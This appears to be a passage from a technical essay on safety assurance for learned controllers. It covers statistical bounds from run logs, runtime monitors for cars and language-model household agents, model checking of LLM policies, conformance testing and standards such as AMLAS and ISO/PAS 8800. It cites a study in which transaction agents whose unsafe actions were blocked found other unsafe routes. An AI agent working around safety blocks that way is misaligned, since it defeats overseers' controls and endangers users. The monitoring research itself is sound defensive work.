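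The lift example shows how the guarantee can fail as a result. Suppose the robot waits 500 steps in the first recorded run and then boards. The algorithm lists two states, "waiting" and "boarded". In this chain, waiting always ends in boarding, so errors in the transition probabilities can't change the outcome. B is then 1 under the earlier work's definition, and the condition requires only about 70 visits to "waiting". The run already contains 500, so the algorithm stops and reports that the robot never gives up, but it actually gives up half the time. About 43% of first runs would produce this mistake, although δ limits the error probability to 5%.

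If someone had listed "gave up" in advance, smoothing would have given that exit a positive probability. B would then be about 170, and the condition would require about 2 million visits, so the algorithm would keep collecting runs. Listing every combination of the yes-or-no conditions in advance can prevent the algorithm from ever stopping, because a state that the system can't reach never gets any visits. Someone has to use knowledge of the system to exclude such states.

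For driving, Wang and colleagues use the weaker guarantee with raw frequencies, which requires between 185 and 1,016 runs. The earlier work shows that a chain built this way gives a probability of failure in a run exactly equal to the share of recorded runs that failed, so the operator could get the same figure, with the same confidence, by counting failures. The chain is useful because it also estimates the risk from states in the middle of a run, which a monitor needs, but the theorem covers only the risk from the start.

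Wang and colleagues recorded 30 runs per scenario, which allows an error of about 25 percentage points at 95% confidence under the standard bound. Reducing the error to 10 points at the same confidence would take 185 runs.

### How the monitor performed

The monitor intervenes when the estimated probability of staying safe falls below a threshold θ. It can also check deadlines by adding a countdown to the state. For example, one traffic rule gives the car ten seconds to stop after a yellow light. The countdown has 100 steps, and if it ends before the car stops, the state counts as unsafe.

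In the driving tests, θ = 0.3 produced no false alarms, and the warnings came up to 15.84 seconds before the violation. Raising θ to 0.7 extended the longest warning to 38.66 seconds, but the monitor raised an alarm in every safe scenario. At θ = 0.5, it raised one in 75% of them. In one of the two collision scenarios, the warning came only 0.34 seconds before the violation at θ = 0.3 and 23.87 seconds before it at θ = 0.7. For that scenario, no tested setting combined an early warning with few false alarms.

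In the household tasks, the monitor either stopped the agent or added a warning to its prompt:

| Intervention | Unsafe runs | Completed tasks |
|---|---|---|
| None | 40.6% | 59.4% |
| Stop at θ = 0.3 | 29.2% | 49.0% |
| Stop at θ = 0.5 | 21.4% | 41.1% |
| Stop at θ = 0.7 | 5.2% | 20.3% |
| Stop at θ = 0.9 | 2.6% | 10.4% |
| Warn the agent at θ = 0.9 | 14.1% | 47.7% |

Warnings to the agent cut unsafe runs by about two-thirds and kept four-fifths of the completed tasks. A monitor can be useful without a valid guarantee, because an imperfect estimate may still rate dangerous situations as riskier than safe ones. But these results come from tests of the monitor, so they support only the statistical claims those tests allow.

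Blocking individual unsafe actions may not make the whole task safe. *Toward Safe LLM Agents* (Dantas, Nowroozi and colleagues, 2026) reviews 38 studies of specifying and enforcing safe behaviour in language-model agents. In one study of agents that carry out transactions, 94% of unsafe actions were blocked, but in most settings the agents completed fewer than 5% of tasks both safely and correctly because they found other unsafe routes. Dantas and colleagues warn that the finding comes from a single study and needs replication.

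### Querying the policy in every reachable state

An engineer with access to the policy can query it on states the system has not yet visited. Gross, Spieker and Gotlieb (2025) do this in *Verifying Memoryless Sequential Decision-making of Large Language Models*, starting from an MDP of the environment. Their program turns the initial state into a written prompt, asks the language model for an action, and looks up in the MDP which states could follow. It repeats this for each new state until no new ones appear. The result is a Markov chain of every state the policy can reach in that environment, from which a model checker calculates the exact probability of failure.

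Five small language models were tested on three tasks. In Frozen Lake, the agent crosses a slippery 4 × 4 grid with holes in the ice. Four of the models had a 96% to 98% probability of falling into the water, compared with 18% for a policy trained specifically for the task. The fifth never fell in, but it could reach only four states, so it could never get to the goal, which is at least six moves away. In a taxi task, three of the five models were certain to run out of fuel.

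The method queries the model at least once per state. In a stock-market task, one model took 678 seconds to cover 691 states. At that speed, a million states would take more than 11 days. A model that writes out its reasoning before answering took over four hours for 17 states in Frozen Lake, and it did not finish the stock-market task within the five-hour limit.

For the delivery robot, the operator could add wet floors and the ramp to an MDP of the building and query the policy in the resulting states. If the policy is deterministic, one query shows whether the robot keeps driving over a wet floor, without 299 staged encounters. But the answer holds only for that exact description. Gross and colleagues include only the current state in the prompt, and they fix the random seed so that the model always gives the same answer to the same prompt. If the real robot's decision also depends on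 ten yes-or-no details, such as whether it is running late, each state has up to 1,024 variants to query. If the language model samples its answers when deployed, the result for one seed doesn't measure the robot's propensity to keep driving.

The environment model remains an assumption, including the probability someone entered for a collision if the vehicle keeps driving. If the MDP has no ramp, the program does not account for one. Translating written requirements into such models automatically is difficult. On one benchmark that Dantas and colleagues cite, only 24.8% to 34.2% of language models' translations into PDDL, a formal language for planning tasks, had the right meaning.

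### Models with probability intervals

An interval model gives each transition a range of probabilities instead of one number. It therefore represents a set of chains, one for each permitted combination of values, and a model checker can calculate the highest risk of any chain in the set.

Based on the log, the robot's probability of driving on when it meets a wet floor is between 0 and 53%, and at most about 0.9% of runs meet one. The robot would therefore drive on over a wet floor in at most 0.53 × 0.9%, or about 0.5%, of runs, with at least 90% confidence that both limits hold. It never did so in the log, so the probability that driving on causes a collision could be anywhere from 0 to 100%, and up to 0.5% of runs could end in a collision this way. A range is much more informative than a single estimate because its width shows how little the operator knows, and it doesn't depend on a choice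 of smoothing constant.

Skurka, Junges and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Robust Markov Models for Safe Runtime Monitoring*, use intervals for monitors that can't observe the true state directly. A plane's camera, for instance, gives only uncertain information about vehicles on a runway. Their monitor reports the highest risk under any model within the intervals that fits the camera's observations. They prove that if the true model lies inside the intervals, the reported risk is never lower than that from a monitor that uses the true model.

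Widening the probability intervals doesn't correct for a state missing from the model. Skurka and colleagues assume that the modeller knows the states and the possible transitions, for example from the laws of motion. They also prove that their learning procedure converges to an optimal model as it collects more data, but an operator can't tell from this whether the intervals contain the true probabilities after 1,000 runs.

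### When covering every transition proves something

Under strict conditions, a finite set of tests can prove that a system behaves exactly as specified. The system must be deterministic, the tester must be able to reset it, and its number of states must have a known upper bound.

Suppose the specification for the robot's stopping rule has two states. After a wet reading, the robot must receive two dry readings in a row before it drives again:

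| State | Dry reading | Wet reading |
|---|---|---|
| Clear | Drive, stay in "clear" | Stop, go to "alert" |
| Alert | Stop, go to "clear" | Stop, stay in "alert" |

The tester sees only whether the robot drives or stops. Three short tests, "dry", "wet, dry" and "wet, wet", are enough to exercise all four transitions. Suppose a faulty controller stays in "alert" forever after a wet reading. It passes all three tests, because in these tests stopping is the correct response at each step after a wet reading. But the robot will never drive again. Transition coverage checks what the robot does at each transition but not which state it ends up in.

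The W-method, developed in the 1970s, adds inputs that tell the states apart. In this example, one more dry reading is enough, because the robot should drive from "clear" and stop from "alert". After removing tests that are only the beginning of longer ones, the tester has three:

- dry, dry
- wet, dry, dry
- wet, wet, dry

The middle test exposes the faulty controller, which stops at the end instead of driving. Passing all three tests guarantees that a deterministic controller with at most two states will respond correctly to every sequence of readings, however long, including sequences that were never tested.

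The guarantee depends on the controller having at most two states. Suppose another controller enters a third state after two wet readings in a row, and from there drives on at the next wet reading. It passes all three tests because none of them contains three wet readings in a row, but the robot would still drive over a wet floor.

To allow for a controller with up to m states, the W-method inserts every possible sequence of m − 2 extra readings before the final dry reading. For m = 3, this gives six tests, including "wet, wet, wet, dry", which exposes the fault. In this example, the number of tests is 3·2^(m−2):

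| Largest number of states allowed | Tests |
|---|---|
| 2 | 3 |
| 3 | 6 |
| 5 | 24 |
| 10 | 768 |
| 20 | 786,432 |
| 40 | about 825 billion |

With ten possible readings instead of two, each extra state would multiply the number of tests by about ten.

Real software can easily exceed such limits. A counter from 0 to 255 has 256 states by itself. Passing the tests does not show that m was large enough, because a controller with more than m states may pass them too. The limit has to come from the design, for example the amount of memory the controller can use.

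A test suite's fault domain is the class of systems for which its guarantee holds. One way to define it is to limit the number of states, but recent work allows a much larger class for the same tests. For this controller, the tester need only assume that every state can be reached within k readings from either the start state or the state after one wet reading. With k = 10, the 3,072 tests that the W-method would use for 12 states are complete for this class, which includes controllers with up to 3,071 states. The tester still has to justify k. A fault that appears only after twenty wet readings in a row lies outside this fault domain.

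### Combining learning, checking and testing

Black-box checking uses conformance tests to correct a learned model. An algorithm learns a first model by trying inputs on the system, and a model checker searches that model for a violation of the property. If it finds one, the algorithm runs the inputs that lead to the violation on the real system. Either the system also violates the property, so the fault is real, or its behaviour differs from the model, and the algorithm corrects the model. If the model checker finds no violation, the algorithm runs conformance tests on the system and corrects the model if any disagree with it.

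Suppose the learned model of the robot's controller has only the states "clear" and "alert", and the model checker confirms that in this model the robot never drives on at a wet reading. A conformance suite for three states then includes three wet readings in a row, and the real robot drives on at the third, so the algorithm finds a fault that was missing from the model. If the suite had found no difference and the controller had at most three states, the property would have been proved for the controller as well as the model.

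Tappler, Aichernig and colleagues (2021), in *L\*-based learning of Markov decision processes*, extend this kind of active learning to systems with random behaviour. They point out that the quality of a passively learned model depends largely on the fixed log it is learned from, whereas an active algorithm can direct tests towards parts of the system it has barely explored. In their experiments, active learning produced more accurate models than a leading passive method from about the same amount of data.

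The W-method can't give certainty when a system behaves randomly. In an example from Tappler and colleagues, pressing the button on a faulty coffee machine after inserting a coin produces coffee 90% of the time and otherwise resets the machine. Getting coffee once doesn't rule out the reset, so the tester has to repeat each test, and the result is again only a statistical bound. Tappler and colleagues prove that their learned model converges to the correct one as the number of recorded runs grows without limit, but this doesn't bound the error after a fixed number of runs. They also assume that the current state, the chosen action and the visible response together determine the next state. The robot violates this assumption if it can randomly become late without any visible sign and then treats wet floors differently.

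## Reaching an acceptance decision from the three kinds of evidence

Before letting the robot work where floors may be wet, the operator needs upper bounds on how often it will keep driving across a wet floor and how often doing so ends in a collision. Staged tests can provide both bounds, while coverage of the log provides neither. A proof can replace some of the tests of whether the robot keeps driving. The operator also has to decide what the robot does in a state missing from the model, because no set of tests or proofs will include every state.

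### What the operator can claim

Suppose the operator has the log of 1,000 runs, has staged 299 wet floors at which the robot always stopped, and has a proof about its controller. From coverage of the log, the operator can write:

In 1,000 logged runs, the robot met a wet floor 4 times, one short of the visit threshold, and stopped each time.

This sentence describes the past and would still be true if the robot drove on tomorrow. The 53% upper limit on the probability of driving on comes from the same four encounters, but it is a statistical claim.

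The staged tests support a prediction:

> With 95% confidence, this version of the robot drives on at no more than 1% of wet floors like those in the test.

If 299 forced crossings also produce no collisions, the operator can add with the same confidence that at most 1% of such crossings end in a collision.

The proof supports a sentence without a confidence level:

> For every wetness reading from 0.6 to 1, and every path reading from 0 to 1, this controller chooses to stop.

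This sentence is about readings, so the operator still has to find out what readings wet floors produce. If the sensor gives at least 0.6 on each of 299 representative wet floors, then with 95% confidence at most 1% of wet floors give a lower reading, and the controller drives on at no more than 1% of them. That takes as many trials as testing the whole robot, but if an engineer later changes the controller, the operator can keep the sensor results and repeat only the proof. It also doesn't matter whether the robot was late or heavily loaded during the trials, because the controller has only two inputs.

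| | Coverage of the log | Statistical testing | Formal verification |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claim | The log contains 4 wet floors and no instance of driving on | The robot drives on at no more than 1% of wet floors, with 95% confidence | The controller stops at every wetness reading of 0.6 or more |
| What it quantifies over | 1,000 recorded runs | All wet floors of the kind sampled | All readings in the stated range, recorded or not |
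| Assumptions | Correct state labels in the log | Independent, representative encounters; unchanged software; a reliable check for failures | An accurate copy of the controller; for a claim about floors, also a sensor that reads at least 0.6 and working brakes |
| Cost | Almost nothing once the log exists | 299 staged encounters, and more after each software change | Little computation for a tiny network, possibly too much for a large one, plus sensor trials |
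| Untaken actions | Gives a count of zero | Limits the propensity; limits the consequence only if testers force the action | Can rule out the action for the stated inputs; the consequence depends on what the modeller assumed |

### A procedure for accepting the robot

1. Write down the claim before looking at the evidence. For example, the operator might want wet-floor collisions in at most 1 in a million deliveries. This rate is the product of the share of deliveries that meet a wet floor, the propensity to drive on and the probability that driving on causes a collision. The log limits the share to about 0.9%, and the two sets of 299 trials limit each of the other factors to 1%, so the product is about 0.9 in a million. But each limit has up to a 5% chance of being wrong, which leaves only 85% confidence in the whole claim. For 95% overall, the operator needs about 425 trials of each kind,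 all without a failure.

2. Record how the modeller built the model, in enough detail for another engineer to rebuild it. The record should include the definition of each state, the software version, the visit threshold and the reason for choosing it. It should also list the twelve pruned states with their counts, coverage before and after pruning (28/40 and 28/28), and the number of runs that contained a state found in no other run. States known only from other sources, such as the ramp to the loading bay, belong on the list with a count of zero.

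3. List the actions that are available but untaken, starting from the commands that the robot's motors accept. The log can't supply this list, although it shows which entries have a count of zero. Sort the list by the worst credible outcome if the robot took the action, ignoring how likely it is to do so. Driving on over a wet floor where people walk would be near the top, and waiting at an open door near the bottom.

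4. Test or verify the severe actions directly, by staging the situation, querying the policy or proving a property of the controller. The operator can also block an action, for example with a simple circuit that cuts the motor whenever the wetness reading reaches 0.6. The claim then depends on the circuit, which stays the same when engineers retrain the policy. If none of this is possible, the operator should exclude the situation from the robot's permitted use, perhaps by keeping it parked while cleaners are at work.

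5. Decide what the robot does in a state that the model lacks, and test that response too.

### States the model lacks

The robot's software has to detect a missing state before it can respond to it. If the software always picks the most similar of the 28 remaining states, it may label a wet floor "corridor" and keep driving. A safer design keeps the definitions of the twelve pruned states as triggers for a fallback, and also falls back when a situation is too unlike all 40 original states.

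The robot needs to check both the quality of its sensor data and the situation it is in. Hawkins (2025), in *Use case application of PD ISO/PAS 8800 for machine learning (ML) components*, distinguishes the syntactic input space, meaning the format and characteristics of the data, from the semantic input space, meaning the conditions in which the car must operate safely. Hawkins describes a traffic-sign detector for a self-driving car that can reject images that are too dark or noisy, or that show camera damage, and a rejected image can put the car into a safe state. A sharp, well-lit photograph of a wet floor would pass a check like this, so the robot also needs a way to detect the water, such as a wetness sensor.

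SCSC-153B, a set of assurance objectives for autonomous systems from the Safety-Critical Systems Club, includes the objective that "operational inputs inconsistent with training inputs are tolerated". For the robot, the operator has to decide whether "tolerated" means stopping, deferring to another controller or handing over to a person.

Stopping makes sense in a wet corridor, but a robot that stops in a lift doorway blocks the lift. In the doorway, it could switch to its old software, provided that the old software has a better record there. At 1 metre per second, the robot travels 8 metres in the 8 seconds a remote supervisor takes to respond, so it should normally stop before calling for help.

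The fallback needs its own evidence. The robot's log contains only four stops on a wet floor. The robot came to rest each time, but four such stops are still compatible with skidding at up to 53% of stops. Testers can also use the 299 staged encounters to check this if they record where the robot comes to rest as well as whether it chose to stop.

### How often the fallback runs

For each use of the fallback, the robot should log the time, place, software version, sensor readings, trigger and outcome. The operator should then divide the number of runs with at least one use by the total number of runs. Counting every use would exaggerate the problem if the robot stopped and restarted ten times at one puddle.

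The operator can use the original log to decide how many fallbacks should reopen the acceptance decision. Judging by that log, up to about 36 runs per 1,000 will reach a pruned or new state and trigger the fallback. At that rate, about 1% of batches of 1,000 runs would have 51 or more fallbacks by chance, so 51 is a reasonable limit. At 100 deliveries a day, the operator would check 36 batches a year and have about a 30% chance of at least one false alarm. This is acceptable if reopening the decision begins with someone reading the fallback log.

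One dangerous state can become more common without bringing the total to its limit. If wet floors rose from 4 to 14 per 1,000 runs and nothing else changed, the total would be at most 46, still below the limit. Wet floors therefore need their own limit, such as 10 per 1,000 runs. At the original rate, fewer than 1% of batches would reach it, but if wet floors became five times as common, more than 99% would. This limit of 1% is also just above the 0.9% assumed in the collision claim.

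An unusually low rate also deserves attention. At the original rate, the chance of meeting no wet floor in 1,000 runs is 1.8%, so if the wet-floor fallback never activates in those runs, someone should check the sensor.

Some events should reopen the decision even if they occur only once. If the robot drives on once in about 300 encounters, the 95% upper limit on its propensity to do so rises from 1% to about 1.6%, and the collision claim no longer follows. A failed fallback or a severe state that nobody had listed should also reopen the decision.

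The fallback log omits every missing state that the software failed to recognise. To estimate how often this happens, someone has to review a random sample of the runs in which the fallback did not operate. If 299 sampled runs contain no such state, then, with 95% confidence, at most 1% of all runs without a fallback contain one.

Using a system can also reveal hazards that a fallback would never detect. Paterson, Hawkins and colleagues (2025), in *Safety Assurance of Machine Learning for Autonomous Systems*, mention software that helps doctors diagnose prostate cancer. After deployment, users found that it could classify a sample correctly but mark too little of the tissue, a hazard missing from the original analysis. This led to a new hazard analysis.

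### What assurance guidance asks for

Published guidance on safety-critical machine learning requires data that cover the intended conditions, but it doesn't treat coverage as sufficient. The University of York's *Verification of the learned model* focuses on how well the test data cover those conditions and requires them to be separate from the data used for learning, so the robot's 1,000 runs can't be used for both learning and testing. It also requires evidence about every defined operating scenario, from tests or from analysis of the learned algorithm. If nobody has defined the ramp as a scenario, the evidence can be complete without covering it.

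Hawkins, Paterson and colleagues (2021) introduced AMLAS, a more detailed method from York, in version 1 of *Guidance on the Assurance of Machine Learning in Autonomous Systems (AMLAS)*. Paterson and colleagues (2025) present it in six stages, from defining the component's role to monitoring it in use. Each stage adds to a safety case, which is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is safe in a particular setting.

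AMLAS requires developers to justify their data on four criteria: relevance to the intended setting, accuracy, balance between classes, and completeness. Completeness is the closest to coverage. In the traffic-sign example, which both York publications from 2025 use, the data must include every viable combination of six features: rain, fog, glare, ambient light, how obscured the sign is, and how damaged it is. Three features have four levels each and the other three have three, so there are up to 4³ × 3³ = 1,728 combinations.

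Even one image per combination can be more than a large dataset provides. The dataset that Hawkins describes has about 52,000 images of 43 types of sign. Covering all 1,728 combinations for every type would take 74,304 images, or 371,520 with a threshold of 5. The dataset had too few images with heavy rain, so the developers added synthetic ones, partly with generative AI, and checked a random sample of them. Synthetic images can fill a gap in coverage, but coverage doesn't show whether they resemble real rain closely enough.

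Paterson and colleagues say that complete coverage is unlikely for most real systems and recommend other kinds of verification too. The final test data must be independent of development and should contain more difficult cases than ordinary use does, such as an obscured sign in fog and low light. Developers add formal verification where possible, then test the component on the intended hardware and monitor it in use, with a recovery mode in case it stops meeting its requirements. In the traffic-sign example, the detector kept its required accuracy up to a simulated haze level of 0.5, but someone still has to establish how dense a real fog that level represents.

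AMLAS was designed mainly for supervised learning, in which a model learns from labelled examples. *Assuring the Safety of Reinforcement Learning Components* (2025) explains that AMLAS doesn't directly apply to reinforcement learning, and adapts it under the name AMLAS-RL. The paper's example, a wheeled vehicle that must reach a goal without colliding, is similar to the delivery robot.

The current specification for road vehicles is ISO/PAS 8800, which ISO published in December 2024. According to Hawkins, it requires developers to look for gaps in a dataset that could lead to a safety violation, and to prevent those gaps or reduce their effects. Each data requirement must be traceable to a safety requirement. Developers must also test the component against pass/fail criteria, both by itself and in the complete AI system, and then confirm that the system meets its safety requirements inside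 the vehicle.

ISO/PAS 8800 also requires developers to report any part of the input space in which the component doesn't meet its safety requirements. If the same rule applied to the delivery robot, its modeller would have to tell the people responsible for the whole robot about any requirement it didn't meet on wet floors, instead of simply deleting "wet floor". They could then add a motor cut-off or restrict the robot's use.

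The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) uses the term "learning assurance" for the part of its framework that deals with errors in how developers prepare data and train a model. EASA's *Trustworthiness of machine learning based systems* lists correct, complete and representative data among the aims of learning assurance. The process also includes independent verification of the data and the learned model. EASA supported a two-year project, MLEAP, on methods for checking that data are complete and representative, including for rare "corner cases".

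EASA's framework is still changing. The latest final version of its concept paper, Issue 02, was published in March 2024. In June 2026 EASA released a proposed Issue 03, which adds reinforcement learning, for a ten-week consultation. EASA has separately proposed detailed specifications (NPA 2025-07), which also cover human factors and ethics. A second set will deal with individual areas of aviation. AVweb's *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit* reported in September 2026 that comments on the first set had closed in March and that EASA had yet to respond.

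*Formulating a Learning Assurance Based Framework for AI Based Systems in Aviation* (2026) criticises EASA's framework for giving developers little guidance on turning assumptions about operation into requirements for a learned component. The robot's operator would face the same difficulty, because knowing that the robot must handle wet floors doesn't settle which depths of water, types of flooring and lighting conditions the data have to include.

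### When a safety case makes weak evidence look strong

A safety case can make weak evidence look rigorous, because its diagrams, numbered claims and signatures may reassure readers who never check whether each claim follows from its evidence. The traffic-sign example has two weaknesses of this kind, although experts wrote it to demonstrate good practice.

The dataset had to contain an equal number of images of each road sign. It had too few images of some signs warning about wildlife, so the developers combined those signs into one class. As with pruning, this improved the figure without adding any data. The merge may be harmless if the car should respond to all these signs in the same way, but balance between classes is not evidence that it should.

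The other concerns location. The detector must place stop signs within 1.2 metres of their true position, but its developers measure mean average precision, a score that depends partly on how well predicted boxes overlap the true ones. Paterson and colleagues and Hawkins both propose to show that any detection with too little overlap to count as correct also breaks the 1.2-metre limit. To support the safety claim, they would have to show the reverse, that any detection outside the limit has too little overlap to count as correct. Otherwise a detector could achieve the required score while placing some signs 2 metres from their true position.

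Paterson and colleagues acknowledge that reusing a safety argument in the wrong setting can be dangerous. To address this, they propose templates with blanks for the facts about each system and marked places for assumptions and justifications. A more general reply to the objection is that readers can find the mistakes in a written argument. If the developers had reported only a score of 0.90, no reader could have noticed that one step of the argument runs in the wrong direction.

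This reply holds only if somebody looks for the mistakes, and the reversed step appears in both publications. Evidence that AMLAS makes systems safer is also limited. Teams have applied it to sepsis treatment, emergency braking for pedestrians and wildfire alerts. Paterson and colleagues describe this as some evidence of applicability, but they leave open how to justify the data criteria on safety grounds.

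The operator should therefore give the safety case to someone outside the team and ask them, for each claim, how the evidence could be true and the claim false. Suppose the case concludes that the robot is safe on wet floors because every state in its model occurs in at least 5 runs. A reviewer with the list of pruned states would need about a minute to see that the model contains no states with wet floors.
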